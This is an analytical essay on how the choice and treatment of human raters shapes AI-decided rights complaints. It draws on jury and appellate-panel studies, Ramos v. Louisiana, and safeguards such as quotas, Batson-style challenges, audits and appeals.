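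One test of this used a total of 200 human ratings of offensiveness. When GPT-5.2 played someone over 50, its average for that age group was off by 28 percentage points.

| Method | Ratings from over-50s | Error for over-50s | Average error, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 playing the part | 0 | 28.4 points | 19.7 points |
| Correction, random sample | 21.6 | 5.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Correction, more ratings where the model errs | 25.8 | 5.2 points | 6.0 points |

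Nearly all the benefit came from having some real ratings. Targeting them helped the over-50s slightly but made the average across age groups worse. Targeting also collected fewer ratings from Black raters than random sampling did (6.8 against 9.0), because it followed the model's predicted errors rather than group size. A developer who wants a minimum number of ratings from each group has to set one. The correction also applies only to averages over many texts, so it can't show which complaint the model got wrong.

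Oversampling puts more work on the people it is meant to help. If ten minority raters supply three judgments on each of 1,000 complaints, each reads 300 complaints. The other 90 raters each read about 56 to supply five judgments per complaint. Mehrotra and colleagues say developers should tell raters about this burden and pay them for it.

Paying minority raters more gives other people a reason to claim they belong to the minority. Saakyan and colleagues note that raters with several nationalities may report whichever earns the most. If 2% of everyone else falsely claims to belong, impostors make up 15% of the claimants for a 10% minority and two thirds for a 1% minority.

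A community can reduce that risk by collecting the data itself, since it is better placed to know its members and can refuse to release what might endanger them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered about 300 hours of labelled speech from some 2,500 people in ten days and kept control of the recordings. But those people were reading sentences aloud, which leaves little room for disagreement. On a contested right, the organisation running the collection would decide whose dissent to record, and Lovelace's case shows why a community's official membership list may not be a safe guide. Outsiders would also find it harder to check data that the community keeps private.

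The developer can instead have the system *abstain*, giving no figure for a group when it has too few of that group's judgments. If it required at least three minority ratings per complaint, it would abstain on 99% of complaints with five random raters each, and on 41% with 30. A new complaint has no ratings, so the rule has to use something else, such as how well the model predicts minority raters' judgments on similar complaints that weren't in its training data.

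A model can help people decide where to spend money on human ratings. Saakyan and colleagues trained one to pick out items that only one cultural quadrant would call unsafe. Its F1 score was 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for flagging everything. This advantage is small, and the model would leave many of the disputed complaints unflagged.

Abstaining protects a minority only if a person then decides the case. If the pooled finding stands whenever the minority's figure is missing, its members are no better off than if the system had not abstained. Even when cases do go to a judge, the smallest groups will wait longest, because the system will abstain most often on their complaints.

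## Does the make-up of a panel change verdicts in human courts?

Predicting minority raters' judgments, even perfectly, can protect people only if changing who decides a case sometimes changes the outcome. Human courts provide the most direct evidence on whether it does, because chance partly determines who sits on a jury or a panel of judges, so researchers can compare the decisions of differently composed groups.

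A minority member can affect a verdict by voting differently from the person who would otherwise have had the seat. They can also change how the other members judge, by telling them something they didn't know or just by being in the room. Jury learning combines votes that a model has predicted separately, so it can reproduce only the first effect.

### One Black person in the jury pool

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) examines more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. It compares trials by whether the jury pool, the larger group of citizens from which the jury was chosen, included any Black people. This varied from day to day, more or less by chance. Comparing the juries themselves would have been misleading, because lawyers can reject some potential jurors, and their choices depend on the case.

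| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

After adjustment for differences between cases, juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. White defendants were convicted more often with mixed pools, so these pools weren't simply more lenient.

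This effect is large given that most of the mixed pools had only one or two Black members, who often weren't seated on the six-person jury. But even a person who isn't seated can affect the trial. If a prosecutor uses up a challenge to remove that person, a white juror the prosecutor would otherwise have removed may stay. Court records also give one verdict per jury, not each juror's opinion. The study therefore can't separate the effects of Black jurors' own votes, their influence on other jurors, and the lawyers' choices. It also can't show which verdicts were correct.

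In a 2021 paper, Mark Hoekstra and Brittany Street used a similar method to study gender in two large Florida counties. Juries with more members of the defendant's sex were less likely to convict on drug charges, but they detected no effect on other charges.

### Votes before anyone has spoken

An experiment can record what each juror thinks. *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) describes one in which 200 people in Michigan, most of them on jury duty at the time, watched a half-hour summary of a real trial of a Black man accused of sexually assaulting white victims. They formed 29 six-person mock juries, of which 14 were all white and 15 had four white members and two Black members. White participants were assigned at random to one kind of jury or the other.

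The participants could see who else was on their jury, and voted privately before any discussion. In all-white juries, 50.5% voted guilty, compared with 33.8% of white members and 23.3% of Black members in mixed juries. White jurors were therefore less likely to vote guilty in mixed juries even before they had heard their Black colleagues' views.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each mechanism contributed.

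| Jury | Average share voting guilty before discussion |
|---|---|
| All white | 50.5% |
| Mixed, if white members had voted as they did in all-white juries | 41.4% |
| Mixed, as members actually voted | 30.3% |

Black members' own votes account for about 9 percentage points of the difference, and the change in white members' votes accounts for about 11. Only 30 participants were Black, so this split is uncertain. But a model that had learned white jurors' judgments from all-white juries would have predicted 41% for mixed juries, missing more than half of the difference.

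Mixed juries also talked for longer, 51 minutes on average compared with 38 for all-white juries. They covered more of the 46 main facts of the case (30.5 against 25.9) and made fewer factual errors (4.1 against 7.3). Much of this came from white jurors, who raised more facts and made fewer errors when Black jurors were present. Racism came up in five all-white juries and nine mixed ones. Somebody objected that it wasn't relevant in all five of those all-white juries and in two of the mixed ones.

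Sommers suggests that sitting on a mixed jury made white jurors more careful to avoid prejudice, or made them expect that they would need to justify themselves. The experiment didn't measure either motive, so some jurors may just have wanted to fit in.

The study also showed no effect on verdicts. Sixteen juries acquitted, 12 hadn't agreed after an hour, and only one, an all-white jury, convicted. All-white juries acquitted slightly more often than mixed ones. A 20-point difference in opening votes had no visible effect on the final decision, although a case with stronger evidence might have given a different result.

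*Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* reports the same problem in a later mock-jury experiment. Deliberating with more diverse peers changed individual minds, but these changes may not easily lead to different decisions. The researchers are now checking the transcripts to see whether white jurors speak earlier or press their preferred verdict more often.

### One judge out of three

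The make-up of a panel can affect outcomes even among professional judges, who have legal training and must give reasons. *Descriptive Representation and Judicial Outcomes in Multiethnic Societies* (Grossman, Gazal-Ayal and colleagues, 2016) examines criminal appeals in Israel, where cases are assigned to three-judge panels partly at random. Arab defendants received lighter punishments if the panel had at least one Arab judge: incarceration was 14% to 20% lower, and prison sentences were 15% to 26% shorter. Ethnic composition made no difference to Jewish defendants. These effects are on punishment, where judges have more discretion than in deciding guilt.

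An Arab judge on such a panel can't win alone, because at least one Jewish colleague has to agree. That doesn't prove influence, since the extra vote could tip a panel whose other two members disagree. But it does limit how much a different vote can achieve by itself. Suppose that each judge decides independently, that most judges favour the defendant with probability $q$, and that a minority judge does so with probability $p$. Replacing one of three ordinary judges with a minority judge changes the defendant's chance of winning by

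$$2q(1-q)(p-q).$$

The factor $2q(1-q)$ is the chance that the other two judges split, which is never more than one half. If $q$ is 30% and $p$ is 40%, the defendant's chance rises from 21.6% to 25.8%. If the minority judge also brings both colleagues up to 40%, the defendant's chance rises to 35.2%. A judge's influence on colleagues can therefore matter more than the judge's own vote, and adding up separate votes would not measure it.

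In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) looked for both effects in the votes of US federal appeal judges, who also sit in threes. They matched votes from similar cases and similar judges across 13 areas of law. They wanted to distinguish four accounts of how women judges might affect a court's decisions, each predicting a different pattern of votes.

| Account | Women vote differently from men | Men vote differently beside a woman |
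|---|---|---|
| Women have a distinct outlook | in most areas of law | no |
| Women represent women's interests | in cases that mainly affect women | no |
| Women have useful information from experience | mainly in sex discrimination cases | yes, in the same cases |
| Training and the job make all judges alike | no | no |

They found neither effect in 12 of the 13 areas. The exception was sex discrimination, where male judges were about 10 percentage points less likely than female judges to side with the person alleging it. Male judges were significantly more likely to side with that person when a woman was on the panel.

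This pattern fits the third account and supports the view that members of an affected group can supply evidence that others lack. It also gives reason not to expect a minority judge to change outcomes in every kind of case. If rights complaints work the same way, reserved seats would change outcomes mainly where the group's experience bears on the case.

The evidence that female judges influence their male colleagues is better than the evidence that women vote differently from men. Researchers can compare how similar men vote with and without a female colleague, but they can't assign a sex to a judge, and male and female judges may differ in other ways. Even if having a female colleague does change how men vote, the reason needn't be that she gives them information. A man might go along with her to avoid conflict, and Boyd and colleagues had too few panels with two women and one man to test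 this fully.

Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, argues that random assignment helps only if researchers restrict which panels they compare. For example, a region with more female judges may also have more liberal male ones, so researchers comparing panels across regions could mistake the male judges' politics for the influence of their female colleagues.

The wider literature is inconsistent. Boyd and colleagues counted about 30 statistical studies of sex and judging. Roughly a third reported clear effects, a third mixed results and a third no effect. In *Trading Diversity?*, Copus, Hübert and Pellaton criticise earlier work on judges' race and gender for using few cases and judges, and designs that limit causal claims.

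Judges may influence one another even when they don't decide cases together. Harris, in *Can Racial Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes?*, examined felony sentencing by trial judges, who sit alone. As the share of Black judges in a courthouse rose, white judges became less likely to imprison Black defendants, and the gap in imprisonment between Black and white defendants fell by up to 7 percentage points. The race of the individual judge made no such difference. New judges don't join courthouses at random, so other changes over the same years may explain part of these results.

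Panel members' influence on each other can also work against minority defendants. In Gothenburg, Sweden, political parties nominate the lay judges who sit beside a professional judge, and the court assigns them to cases at random. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson reported in 2019 that defendants with Arabic-sounding names were more likely to be convicted if a lay judge came from the far-right Sweden Democrats. Lay judges from centrist parties shifted their votes towards those of far-right and far-left colleagues. Some switched even when their vote couldn't change the outcome, apparently to avoid dissenting publicly.

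### What separately predicted votes leave out

In the example complaint, 90% of minority raters and 30% of majority-group raters see a violation, and a modelled jury of 12 needs five minority members to find one. That calculation assumes that jurors vote the same way whoever sits beside them. If the presence of minority jurors raised the majority group's 30% to 40%, three minority members would be enough. If pressure from the majority instead lowered the minority jurors' 90% to 60%, a jury with five of them would average 42.5% and find no violation. A modelled jury could therefore understate or overstate how well the same people would protect the minority if they met.

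The mock juries show that discussion can move people away from their opening votes. If everyone had kept to their private vote, only about two of the 29 juries would have been unanimous, but 17 were unanimous after at most an hour of discussion. A model trained on judgments people made alone predicts something close to the opening votes.

To capture some of the missing effect, a developer could have raters judge a complaint alone, then discuss it in mixed groups and vote again, and train the model on how their votes changed. Telling raters in advance who else will judge the complaint would be cheaper, and might be enough to reproduce the shift that occurred before discussion. But the model would then need data on many combinations of people, and most datasets barely have enough minority raters to predict their individual votes.

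### Ten votes out of twelve

A juror has less influence if the others can reach a verdict without that juror's vote. In 2016 a Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, and the court sentenced him to life without parole. Only Louisiana and Oregon accepted ten votes out of 12. Federal courts and the other 48 states required a unanimous verdict, so two dissenters would have prevented his conviction there.

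In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Constitution requires a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious crime. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion described the origins of the rules that had allowed non-unanimous convictions in Louisiana and Oregon. Louisiana adopted its rule at a constitutional convention in 1898. One committee chairman said the convention's purpose was "to establish the supremacy of the white race", and the delegates also approved a poll tax and literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting.

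The delegates knew that the Constitution didn't let them openly bar Black people from juries, and the US Senate had just called for an investigation into whether Louisiana was excluding them. They chose a rule that never mentioned race but let white jurors outvote the few Black jurors who were seated. At first it took nine votes to convict, and the state raised this to ten in the 1970s. Gorsuch traced Oregon's 1930s rule to the rise of the Ku Klux Klan and efforts to dilute the influence of racial, ethnic and religious minorities on juries.

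The Court based its decision on the Sixth Amendment rather than on this history. It held that the right to a jury trial meant a unanimous jury when the amendment was adopted, after some four centuries of English practice. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that both states had since readopted their rules without any such motive. But a rule can have the same effect whatever its motive. The table shows how often the minority would have too few jurors to block a verdict if 12 jurors were drawn at random from the population.

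| Minority share of population | Unanimity (no minority juror) | Ten votes needed (two or fewer) | Seven votes needed (five or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 7% | 56% | 98% |
| 33% | 0.8% | 18% | 82% |

Requiring ten votes for a verdict instead of unanimity harms a 10% minority far more than a modest shortfall in recruiting its members as jurors would, even though the jury can be just as diverse as before.

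Allowing non-unanimous verdicts may also affect how much jurors listen to each other. If ten votes are enough, ten jurors who agree at the outset can end deliberations immediately. They may still consider the arguments of dissenters whose votes they don't need, as four justices assumed in *Apodaca v. Oregon*, the 1972 case that had allowed such verdicts. Sommers, whose mock juries had to aim for unanimity, leaves open whether the benefits of a mixed jury depend on that requirement.

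Modelled juries normally use an average or a majority vote, so the last column is the closest comparison. Unanimity protects the accused in a criminal trial because disagreement prevents a conviction. Developers who required it for rights complaints would protect the complainant only if they let "violation" stand unless every juror rejected it. If "violation" needed all 12 votes, a single sceptic could defeat the complaint, and the example jury with five minority members would uphold only about one genuine complaint in 7,700.

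If the system instead upheld a complaint unless all 12 jurors rejected it, it would uphold too many unfounded complaints. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of vetoes, that 40% of the minority group and 5% of the majority group see a violation in an unfounded complaint. All 12 jurors would then reject it only about 5% of the time, so the system would uphold it the other 95% of the time. Human jurors can talk until they agree, but separately predicted votes can't change, so a unanimity rule would leave nearly every case to the default unless the developer sent those cases to a person.

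## Who selects the raters, and what that power decides

The delegates in Louisiana weakened Black jurors' votes with a rule that never mentioned race. Whoever selects the raters can weaken a minority's judgments in a similar way, perhaps without meaning to. The selector decides whom to recruit, whose ratings to discard, what to tell the raters, and how to weight and combine their answers. Any of these decisions can change the finding, even if no written rule tells the system to reject a certain kind of complaint.

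### Recruiting people who agree

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to choose the 40 contractors they hired for OpenAI's InstructGPT project, reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. According to Coyne, applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers compared applicants' judgments with their own, graded the written answers and asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups. The last question could help find people who might notice what the researchers would miss, but an applicant who disagreed with the researchers for that reason could fall below the 75% agreement they wanted.

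A test like this can exclude most minority applicants even if they are as careful as everyone else. Suppose a developer screens applicants for a rights system with 20 sample complaints and accepts those who match the researchers' answers on at least 15. Every applicant has an 85% chance of matching on each ordinary complaint. But five of the 20 are the kind that split the two groups in the earlier example, and the researchers see no violation in them. On each of those five, majority-group applicants have a 70% chance of matching the researchers, and minority applicants have a 10% chance.

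About 85% of the majority-group applicants then pass, compared with 21% of the minority applicants. If 90 majority-group and 10 minority raters apply, about 76 majority-group raters and two minority raters pass, so the minority makes up 10% of applicants but less than 3% of the pool. If all 20 complaints had been ordinary ones, 93% of both groups would have passed. Whoever picks the test questions therefore has a lot of control over who ends up in the pool.

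There is some evidence that InstructGPT's results didn't depend on its particular raters. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred its outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training raters did. But both groups were judging general quality, and Ouyang and colleagues say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

Researchers can also keep selecting raters by agreement after hiring them. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that measured raters' performance, for example by their agreement with the researchers, and promoted the best to "super raters".

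Some developers now recruit raters for expertise. In September 2025, xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 of its general raters, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. When Reuters asked for comment, the company pointed to a post announcing that it would expand its team of specialist raters tenfold and hire across science and engineering. Hiring specialists makes sense for technical questions, but a physics degree doesn't help anyone recognise discrimination. Where groups have unequal access to universities, requiring degrees also changes the make-up of the rater pool.

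### Discarding the inconsistent

Most large projects have some careless raters, and removing them can change a lot, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position*. They searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar content differently. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version 0.

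The second of these raters took part in PLURIHARMS, the earlier study of harm ratings. The typical rater there gave scores at least 15 points apart on 37% of the similar pairs they judged. The less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient, scoring harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters, without regard to how lenient they were, therefore raised the average scores and flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

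It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. A rater who gives almost every dangerous prompt 100 will look consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary, so part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from the scale itself. In one test, the researchers even counted a correct distinction against raters, classing them as "marginally inconsistent" if they scored the worse of two prompts 16 to 30 points higher.

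Raters' demographics, politics and psychology explained almost none of their inconsistency, so this filter probably didn't remove any one group disproportionately. The result might differ in a pool where many minority raters worked in a second language.

In the example pool, where 36 of 100 raters see a violation, the majority flips if a filter removes 29 of the 64 who don't. A selector could try several sensible-sounding filters, based on speed, consistency or attention, and keep the one that produced the most plausible findings. A selector who already believed that such complaints were unfounded would think a filter was faulty if it led to the complaints being upheld.

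Developers can also discard complaints instead of raters. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it is common to remove items with high disagreement or give them less weight. For a rights system, this would remove many of the complaints on which groups split. The system would then have to decide similar complaints from examples on which nearly everyone agreed.

### Telling raters what to look for

Coyne notes that small changes in the wording of a question can substantially affect people's answers. One possible instruction asks whether *most people* would find an output offensive. Suppose the selector similarly asks raters whether most people would call the example complaint a violation. Only 36% would, so the correct answer is no. A minority rater who sees a violation but knows that most others don't should also answer "no". If everyone were honest and well informed, all 100 raters would say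 no, and the minority's judgments would disappear from the data without anyone leaving the pool.

Researchers also instruct raters outside the written guidelines. The InstructGPT researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's researchers had a similar channel for their raters. One reply can settle many later judgments, and outsiders who read only the guidelines won't know about it.

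Business Insider reported in 2025 on the instructions xAI gave its raters, whom the company calls AI tutors. According to CBS News, the instructions told them to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The onboarding documents also said that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and that it shouldn't claim both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. The reporting doesn't show how raters applied these instructions or how much Grok changed as a result, and it concerns a chatbot's politics rather than rights complaints. Still, a rater looking for "woke ideology" might mark down an answer that finds discrimination, even when the finding is correct. Instructions with the opposite slant could skew ratings just as much. CBS News describes detailed manuals of preferred ethical stances as a normal part of training chatbots.

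Governments can influence these manuals too. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to write specific rules for raters, train them and check samples of their work. In February 2024, a national standards committee published a list of 31 risks for developers to check for in training data and outputs, including inciting subversion of state power, damaging the country's image, ethnic discrimination, and violating other people's privacy or reputation. China therefore prescribes part of what raters must mark as unacceptable, though the list covers AI-generated content and isn't meant for deciding complaints against the state. If a Tibetan complained of discrimination by officials, the entries on discrimination and on the country's image might lead a rater to opposite answers.

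A US executive order of July 2025 made ideological neutrality a condition for language models that federal agencies buy, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. Developers who want federal contracts therefore have a reason to revise the instructions they give raters, although the order doesn't specify what raters should mark.

### What the instructions leave open

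However detailed the instructions are, raters have to decide some things for themselves. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude *alignment discretion* and compare it with the discretion of judges. They take a set of written principles, work out which of two answers each principle favours, and compare the results with what raters chose. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarises the three possible situations:

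- *Consensus*: all the relevant principles favour the same answer.
- *Conflict*: at least two principles favour different answers.
- *Indifference*: no principle clearly settles the matter.

In the overcrowded prisoner's case, a principle about dignity might favour "violation" while one about deferring to prison authorities favours "no violation". The rater has to choose between them. A surprisingly large part of the data the team studied involved conflict or indifference.

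Buyl and colleagues examined two safety datasets, one of them HH-RLHF, and concluded that raters had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. They count a choice as arbitrary if it goes against an answer the principles agree on. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* suggests that such raters misread or ignored the principles. But someone first has to decide which answer each principle favours, and the rater may have understood the principle differently. The two labels of "misaligned" for detaining a person who had made death threats show how easily one interpretation of a text can be mistaken for its meaning.

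Judges also have discretion, but precedents develop one case at a time, and other courts can correct them. A deployed model can repeat a rater's reading in millions of conversations before anyone reviews that reading. Buyl and colleagues also found that a reward model can closely copy how raters rank the principles, but that a language model trained with it may not. So neither the raters nor the people who select them fully control how the language model behaves.

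It matters more who is recruited when the instructions are vague, because each rater's own view has more influence. Precise instructions shift that influence to the person who wrote them. A safeguard that covers only recruitment can therefore lose much of its effect if the person who selects the raters rewrites the instructions.

### A search that works in both directions

Jury learning can search for the smallest change in jury seats that would reverse a decision, which is as useful to a manipulator as to an auditor. In the example, the search would show either one that cutting the minority seats from five to four turns "violation" into a tie. Manipulation guided by the search is also harder to notice, because it changes the jury as little as possible.

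A selector can even change the result without changing the number of minority seats. Gordon and colleagues let practitioners describe seats by several traits at once, or choose individual jurors. Suppose that only half of the minority raters over 60 see a violation, compared with 90% of the minority as a whole. If they fill the five minority seats, the jury's average falls from 55% to

$$\frac{5\times0.5+7\times0.3}{12}\approx 38\%,$$

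and it finds no violation. A published list that showed only ethnicity would look the same as before. The software does refuse descriptions that too few raters fit, which rules out the narrowest versions of this trick.

The moderators who tried the method mostly aimed to be fair. Gordon and colleagues accept that others may not, and say that a practitioner who selects racist jurors, deliberately or not, will get a racist model.

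Any one of the selector's decisions could also turn the original pool's "no violation" into "violation". The table shows how much each decision would have to change to do this if everything else stayed the same.

| Decision | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | 34 minority raters in 100 instead of ten |
| Discarding | Remove 29 of the 64 raters who see no violation |
| Instructions | A new wording that changes 15 raters' answers |
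| Weighting | Count each minority rater more than 4.5 times |
| Combining | Find a violation at 36% instead of a majority |

Smaller changes can add up to the same result. With 20 minority raters in the pool, the weight needed falls to just over two. If those 20 raters get no extra weight, removing 17 of the 58 people who see no violation would be enough. Someone who checked each decision separately might consider them all reasonable.

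### Why developers might keep the power

Defenders of the selector can point out that somebody has to select the raters. Even developers who advertise on a crowdwork site and take the first 100 applicants are selecting people who happened to use that site and see the advertisement. Gordon and colleagues argue that it is often better to choose decision-makers explicitly than to learn from a large and somewhat random dataset and correct the model afterwards. The organisation that deploys the system remains responsible for the system's decisions.

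InstructGPT supports part of this defence. Coyne could point out inconsistencies in the screening only because Ouyang and colleagues had described it.

Developers' responsibility is harder to rely on. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use modelled juries to avoid taking a position and then escape blame for the results. Coyne calls it "responsibility laundering" when developers only appear to hand responsibility to their raters. A dissatisfied customer can stop paying for a chatbot, but a prisoner whose complaint goes to a system that the prison bought has no such choice, even if the complaint is about the prison itself. Developers can't answer for their choices to people who have no way to learn about those choices or contest them.

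### Publication, lotteries and shared appointments

Several safeguards could give those people more protection. Each leaves the selector some freedom.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published composition | Secret choices about seats and weights | Instructions, discarded raters, which traits to report |
| Lottery under quotas | Picking individuals by hand | Quota categories, instructions, later discarding |
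| Appointment by several parties | One body's control over recruitment | Who counts as a party, how votes combine |
| Right to challenge exclusions | Rejecting and discarding raters | Instructions, weights, people who never applied |
| Outside audit | All four decisions, if the auditor has the raw data | Who chooses the auditor, what happens next |
| Appeal to a differently composed body | The influence of the original pool | Who composes the second body |

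Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and a tool for trying out other juries. Complainants could use the tool to search for the tipping point themselves, but not to find out which applicants had failed the screening test. Publishing more detail about raters could endanger them, since their sexual orientation or ethnicity might identify them even without a name. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the instructions in full but give only group totals for the people hired, rejected and discarded.

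A lottery prevents selectors from choosing people they expect to agree with them. In Sana and colleagues' scheme, any two raters with the same quota characteristics have the same chance of selection. But the researchers chose the seven characteristics, which don't include disability, sexual orientation or political views. They also set no quota for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", because these small or unclear categories could have made a matching panel impossible. The scheme therefore reserves no seats for people who hide a persecuted identity.

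Broad categories can do similar damage. Suppose 5% of a population is Roma and 15% belongs to other ethnic minorities. A quota of ten "ethnic minority" members on a panel of 50 would be proportional, but a panel with no Roma members could meet it. Separate quotas would reserve two or three seats for Roma people without making the lottery any less random.

Dividing the appointments among several parties stops any one party from controlling recruitment. Bosnia and Herzegovina's Constitutional Court has nine judges. The parliament of one of the country's two regions chooses four, the other region's parliament chooses two, and the president of the European Court of Human Rights chooses three, who can't be citizens of Bosnia or its neighbours. In 2000 the court ruled by five votes to four that Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs must have equal status throughout the country. All three groups had judges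 on the court, but the three foreign judges decided the case by joining the two Bosniak judges against the Croat and Serb judges.

Sharing power among named groups can exclude everyone else. Bosnia's constitution reserved its presidency and the upper house of its parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, couldn't stand for either, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled this discriminatory. If a developer let the largest communities appoint the raters, the smallest ones could be excluded in the same way.

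### Challenging an exclusion

The Batson challenge, to which Gordon and colleagues compare objections to a published jury, takes its name from a burglary case in Kentucky. At James Batson's trial, the prosecutor used peremptory challenges, which let lawyers remove potential jurors without giving a reason, to remove all four Black people from the jury pool. An all-white jury convicted Batson, who was Black. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not remove jurors because of their race, and set out a test:

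1. The defendant points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of removals.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
3. The judge decides whether the defendant has proved deliberate discrimination.

In the screening example, 79% of minority applicants failed, compared with 15% of majority applicants, so members of the minority could easily pass the first step of a challenge. The developer would reply that these applicants failed because they disagreed with the researchers too often. That reason doesn't mention ethnicity and is probably sincere. The challenge would fail because nobody meant to discriminate.

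American defendants have had the same difficulty. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result in *Batson*, but warned that prosecutors could easily come up with neutral reasons. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had removed a Black man because of his long hair and beard. The Supreme Court held that a reason doesn't have to be persuasive, or even plausible, to satisfy the second step.

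In 2018, Washington State adopted a stricter rule, which requires judges to refuse a peremptory challenge if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This is a better model for rater pools, because a filter can remove a group by accident. US employment guidelines from 1978 offer a simple way to spot this. They treat it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the screening example, the minority's rate is about a quarter of the majority's.

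Judging filters by their effects could force developers to keep some careless raters if carelessness were more common in one group. Developers can avoid most of this conflict by testing applicants only on complaints whose answers nobody seriously disputes. In the example, that test would pass 93% of each group while still screening out people who don't read the complaints.

Such a right would also require better records than a trial does. Everyone at a trial can see which jurors a lawyer removes, whereas a rejected rater doesn't know who else failed the test, and the complainant may not know there was one. The developer would have to record the group of each rater it rejects or removes, and let complainants or organisations acting for them see the totals.

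### Audit and appeal

An outside auditor with the raw ratings could recombine them with and without each filter and weight, and report how many findings changed. Ghafouri and colleagues did this for one filter. Repeating this check with several reasonable alternatives would show which findings depended on the selector's choices. Instructions are harder to audit because existing ratings can't show how people would have answered a different question. The auditor would have to randomly assign new raters to one of two wordings and compare the resulting findings.

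Such an audit can show that a finding is fragile, but not which version of it is right. The result also depends on who chooses the auditor. A company that chooses its own could pick one that examines seats and weights but never asks to see the instructions.

A complainant can get a new decision only by appealing. The European Court of Human Rights has a version of appeal in which its Grand Chamber rehears a case without the judges from the original chamber, except for that chamber's president and the judge from the state concerned.

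New members don't help much if the second body has the same composition as the first. A single modelled jury of 12 with two minority seats has a 13% chance of finding a violation in the example complaint. Letting a complainant who loses go to a second jury raises the overall chance to 24% if that jury also has two minority seats, and to 58% if it has five. Unfounded complaints would still succeed less than once in 1,000 times, assuming, as in the earlier comparison of vetoes, that 40% of the minority group and 5% of the majority group see a violation in them.

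Those figures assume that only the complainant can appeal. If the state can also appeal, and the losing side always does, every case goes to the appeal jury, and the complainant's chance of winning becomes that jury's 52%. The first jury's composition makes no difference, and whoever composes the appeal jury has all the power that the selector had before. It would be safer for someone other than the original selector to decide the appeal jury's composition, and to do so before any complaints arrive.
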